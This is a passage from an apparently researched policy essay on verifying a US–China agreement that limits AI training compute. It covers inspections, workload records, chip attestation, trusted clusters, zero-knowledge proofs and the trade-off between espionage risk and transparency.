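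*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more optimistic despite its pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. It concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that governments probably could after a few years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread, because companies would have to replace much of their hardware.

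A later review also gives reason for pessimism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. For a meter inside the chip that counts operations, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On that estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, such meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make the world's advanced chips.

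### Following one declared run

The training run in the opening example uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and performs about 3.1×10²⁵ operations. Inspectors have to establish that the run was as declared, that the site did not also carry out a large undeclared run, and that the country has no hidden cluster. As Baker and colleagues point out, the inspection is roughly as reliable as the weakest of these checks. Inspectors do not have to test what the finished model can do, because the company has declared the run.

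An inspection would start with a chip inventory. The company lists its chips by serial number, and inspectors look for a random sample of them. If the company had moved 500 of 10,000 listed chips elsewhere, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. But a sample from the list cannot reveal chips the company left off it.

Some checks on a data centre require a site visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares nuclear facilities with their building plans, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and inspectors could do the same at a data centre. They would also install cameras and make sure that no cable bypasses the monitoring equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections as relatively invasive, but only during setup.

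Inspectors would then need workload records. The company keeps its code, training data and regular snapshots of the model, and gives inspectors only hashes of these files, which they could later use to detect any alteration. The records should show how the chips' time was used. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 32 per cent of them. If inspectors can confirm that declared work used more than 68 per cent, too few chip-hours remain for a hidden run that large.

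A dishonest company could pad its records, for example by claiming that the declared run took the full 90 days when it needed only 45. The remaining 45 days would be enough for 1.6×10²⁵ undeclared operations.

To test the records, inspectors repeat some of the computation. Suppose the company saved 10,000 snapshots, one every 13 minutes. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the snapshot from its start and repeat the training to see whether they get the next snapshot. If 32 per cent of the records were false, a sample of eight intervals would have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. A separate cluster of 100 similar chips could repeat all eight in about a week. Repeating the work would also show how long it takes, which makes it harder for the company to overstate that time, although it could still write deliberately wasteful code.

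Baker and colleagues trace this method to papers from 2021 and 2023. A known weakness is that a company might construct snapshots that pass the test without having done the declared training. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such forgeries, but it is unclear which would be sufficient.

Staff interviews might catch a forgery that the computers miss. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on a team that size had an independent 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of revealing a secret, inspectors would have a 94 per cent chance of learning it. With a team of 20, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. A state project could keep its team small, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work that now requires people.

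The last step is to check for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This would work best for new chips, because companies have already sold millions without tracking them in this way. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million of one model, the H100, in 2024. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would be less than 1 per cent of that, so a register that listed 99 per cent of the chips could still miss it.

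| Step | What it can establish | What it could expose | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Declared chips are where the company says | Chip supply, including how quickly new chips arrive | Check a random sample |
| Site visit | The building has no unlisted chips or unmonitored cables | Military work on the site, weaknesses in its security | Escort inspectors, keep AI clusters away from military facilities |
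| Workload records | Declared work accounts for most of the chips' time | Model designs, the pace of experiments | Give inspectors hashes and leave the data with the company |
| Repeated computation | The records describe work that the chips could have done as claimed | Model designs, code and training data | Use a jointly guarded cluster that releases only the result |
| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts agree with the records | Model designs, security weaknesses, the names of key staff | Agree on a narrow list of questions |
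| Check for undeclared chips | The country has no large hidden cluster | Chip supply, the location of military computers | Sample ownership records, exempt small holdings |

The limits in the last column work best for the records and the repeated computation, where a machine can do the checking, and less well for the site visit and the search for undeclared chips. An escort can steer an inspector away from a military computer room, but the inspector may then wonder what is in it.

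### Chips that sign their own records

Some designs would replace much of this procedure with attestation, in which a chip signs a record of its own work. The chip holds a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. Secure boot ensures that the chip starts only with approved system software. This software records which code and data produced which model and signs the record with the key. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has altered the record. To stop the operator from deleting records, the chip could also keep a count of them that the operator cannot reset.

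In principle this is the most informative method, because the chip has direct access to the code and data. But the signature is worthless if somebody has copied the key or tampered with the software. The chip's designer or manufacturer could have built in a hidden flaw, and the operator has the chip on its premises and can take its time attacking it. For an American chip in a Chinese data centre, Beijing would worry about the maker, as it did in the dispute over Nvidia's alleged backdoors, while Washington would worry about the operator. For a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre, Washington would have to distrust both, since they answer to the same government. Beijing would have the same problem with American chips in American data centres.

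Neither country could settle the matter by examining the chips. Specialists can strip a chip layer by layer and scan it under an electron microscope, but this destroys it, so they could examine only a sample. The record of existing security features is also discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features during 2024. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion.

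Some of these problems arose in a recent trial even though the participants were cooperating. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the trial ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs only code approved by both parties. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so the outside evaluator could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluator knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. A rival government probably would not accept it, because it would be relying on the inspected party to vouch for itself.

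The three main studies differ on how much to expect from the features already in AI chips. Harack and colleagues base one of their two technical approaches on these features and think it could be rolled out quickly if inspectors examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Baker and colleagues think the current and next generations of chips are unlikely to be secure enough, and Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. For a US–China agreement, the doubters have the better case, because physical monitoring may stop the operator from tampering but cannot remove a flaw that the maker put there. Ansari's suggestion that chips only need to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do, has the same limitation.

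### Relying on access and shared equipment

Harack and colleagues' other approach treats the AI chips as untrustworthy and watches them from outside, using monitoring devices in the network that produce hashes of all the traffic. The recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues would do this. Such devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing processes, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory, or take random samples apart, much more easily than with an AI chip.

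Baker and colleagues propose analysing the company's data on a "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspecting side supplies and operates, so that it can believe the results. The host guards the doors, blocks radio signals and examines everything that leaves, so that it can be confident its secrets stay inside. The design would avoid the main weakness of Field Test 34, where inspectors had to rely on the host's laboratories.

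To repeat a training run exactly, inspectors may still need the same kind of chip that the company used, and a Chinese company may have used chips that Washington distrusts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware. One of their interviewees warned that imitating a chip in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, which rules it out for all but tiny samples.

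Harack and colleagues would put the analysis in a neutral data centre, which both governments would build and guard so that neither could see the other's data. The facility might hold code and models from both countries' leading laboratories, which would make it one of the world's most attractive espionage targets. The governments would also have to agree on a location, knowing that the host country could seize the contents if relations broke down.

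Inspectors could already count chips, walk through buildings and question staff, but these methods put foreign officials closest to the host's secrets. The methods that would reveal least depend on equipment that nobody has built or fully tested. If Washington and Beijing wanted an agreement next year, they would have to rely mainly on the kinds of access that governments resisted during the Cold War.

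### What zero-knowledge proofs can hide

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A company that had given inspectors the hashes of its records could, in principle, prove that the recorded operations added up to no more than the declared total. The inspectors would not see the records, the model or the code. Ansari puts cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature mechanisms in his review.

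Even a perfect proof would cover only the data that went into it. It could show that a company's records are consistent, but not that they describe what the chips actually did or that the company owns no other chips. Inspectors would still need cameras, recorders or trusted hardware to check the records against what happens in the building.

A proof also has to reveal its answer, and inspectors could combine answers to learn more. If they could ask whether a run had exceeded one threshold, then another, ten yes-or-no answers could place the run in one of 1,024 ranges. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number and type of questions.

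Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any check that does not leak sensitive information. One of their examples is a secure processor beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips. Secrecy would then depend on the enclosure and the processor as well as on mathematics, so both governments would have to examine that hardware.

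Daley adds that no protocol can decide how much remaining risk a government should accept, or who should interpret ambiguous evidence.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these difficulties reinforce one another. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage.

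Better technology may make this worse, in his view. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power readings, the reports might show how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The host also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might extract from data that inspectors collect today. Better analytical tools can therefore help inspectors detect violations and still make the host less willing to let inspectors in.

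Daley's remedy is filterability, which means designing each monitoring channel so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. A technical body would specify what each instrument could reveal beyond the compliance result. It would also test whether inspectors could learn more by repeating questions or combining answers with other sources, and limit how long they keep data. The inspected government could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. He expects filterability to slow the loop without breaking it.

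Harack and colleagues at least partly answer this argument by pointing out that a check which demonstrates compliance and reveals nothing else may involve no trade-off between transparency and security. The repeated computation comes close to such a check. Inspectors who wanted more certainty could repeat 80 intervals instead of eight, and the trusted cluster would still release only one result. In 1963 each additional inspection would have exposed another piece of Soviet territory, but here additional checking need not expose much more. Daley's loop would therefore be weak at declared sites if both governments trusted the cluster.

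The loop is much stronger in the search for undeclared chips, where more certainty means looking in more places, some of which will be military. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could keep monitored chips in movable containers whose exact location inspectors would not know. They say this idea needs further research, and it would help only with chips the armed forces had declared.

Filterability can also conflict with the need to catch cheats. Baker and colleagues note that a company may be able to forge its results if it knows exactly how inspectors will test them, so inspectors may want to keep some tests secret. But the host then cannot be sure what those tests are looking for. Limiting the output to a pass or fail reduces this danger but does not remove it. Publishing research poses a similar difficulty, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges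 that work on verification could help evaders. Daley would give the most sensitive assessments to a jointly trusted panel that releases its conclusions but keeps its methods private.

Demands for access do not always escalate. Washington reduced its own during the INF talks, and Daley's account fits the test ban debate better than it fits those talks. Whether demands escalate may depend on how badly the leaders want an agreement, and no inspection tool can change how badly they want one.

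Joint testing before negotiations might weaken the loop by giving both governments the same evidence about leaks and missed violations. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, perhaps by each country separately at first. IFP, an American think tank, advised the US government in 2026 to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying out methods by using them to enforce export controls. This would produce practical experience sooner, but Beijing might trust the methods less after encountering them as part of an American policy it opposes.

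### Catching a violation in time

Inspectors can shut down a cluster, but they cannot be sure of finding every copy of a finished model, so they have to carry out their checks during training.

Suppose the company submits hashes every week, inspectors need a week to repeat their sample, and the company has two weeks to explain any discrepancy. The process takes four weeks. An undeclared run of the size in the example would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29 and finish on day 90, so the other government could still respond in time. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take nine days and end before the inspectors finished repeating their sample.

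A host may want to slow verification down further. Harack and colleagues list the delay between an activity and its verification among the terms governments would have to negotiate, because information about last year's military computing is less dangerous to reveal than information about this week's. The delay would also make detection less useful. Governments might compromise by verifying commercial clusters immediately and military ones later, but a cheater would then have an obvious reason to use the military clusters.

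Baker and colleagues list several steps a government could take when the evidence is ambiguous, from asking for clarification to demanding a pause of the cluster. A pause seems particularly valuable because it stops the run while the two sides argue. But it would be expensive for an innocent company, since idling 10,000 chips for two weeks wastes about 3.4 million chip-hours.

The fastest response would be automatic. Designers have proposed chips or servers that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence confirming their compliance. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept hardware that its rival could turn off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the host issue its own licences while inspectors watch. The second option is easier to accept, but the response would no longer be automatic, because the host could keep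 licensing an illegal run after inspectors had noticed it.

### When the threshold ages

Even a well-enforced compute threshold becomes less meaningful as technology improves. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, and that chips double in speed every two years (both rates are invented). After four years, a developer would need one-sixteenth of the computation, and each chip would be four times as fast. About 160 chips could then do in 29 days what once took 10,000 chips the same time.

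Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If governments want to prevent a particular dangerous capability, they have to keep lowering the threshold, which brings ever smaller clusters under inspection. If they want warning of the most advanced projects, they can raise it as those projects grow. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that one group of researchers recommended raising the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The reference agreement is meant to provide warning, so its threshold could rise too. But a higher threshold would miss a smaller run that used a much better algorithm, which might be the development a rival most wanted to know about.

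Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably cannot use compute limits to prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. For this more modest aim, compute remains a useful measure as long as the leading models need far more of it than other models do. It would be less useful if capability came mainly from computation after training, which the reference agreement does not count.

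Some researchers would also restrict algorithms so that the compute threshold becomes outdated more slowly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. Research is much harder to inspect than a large training run, because a few people can develop a new algorithm using experiments far below any practical compute threshold. To detect forbidden work, inspectors would probably have to look at a laboratory's ideas and unpublished results, which are what a rival laboratory would most like to see.
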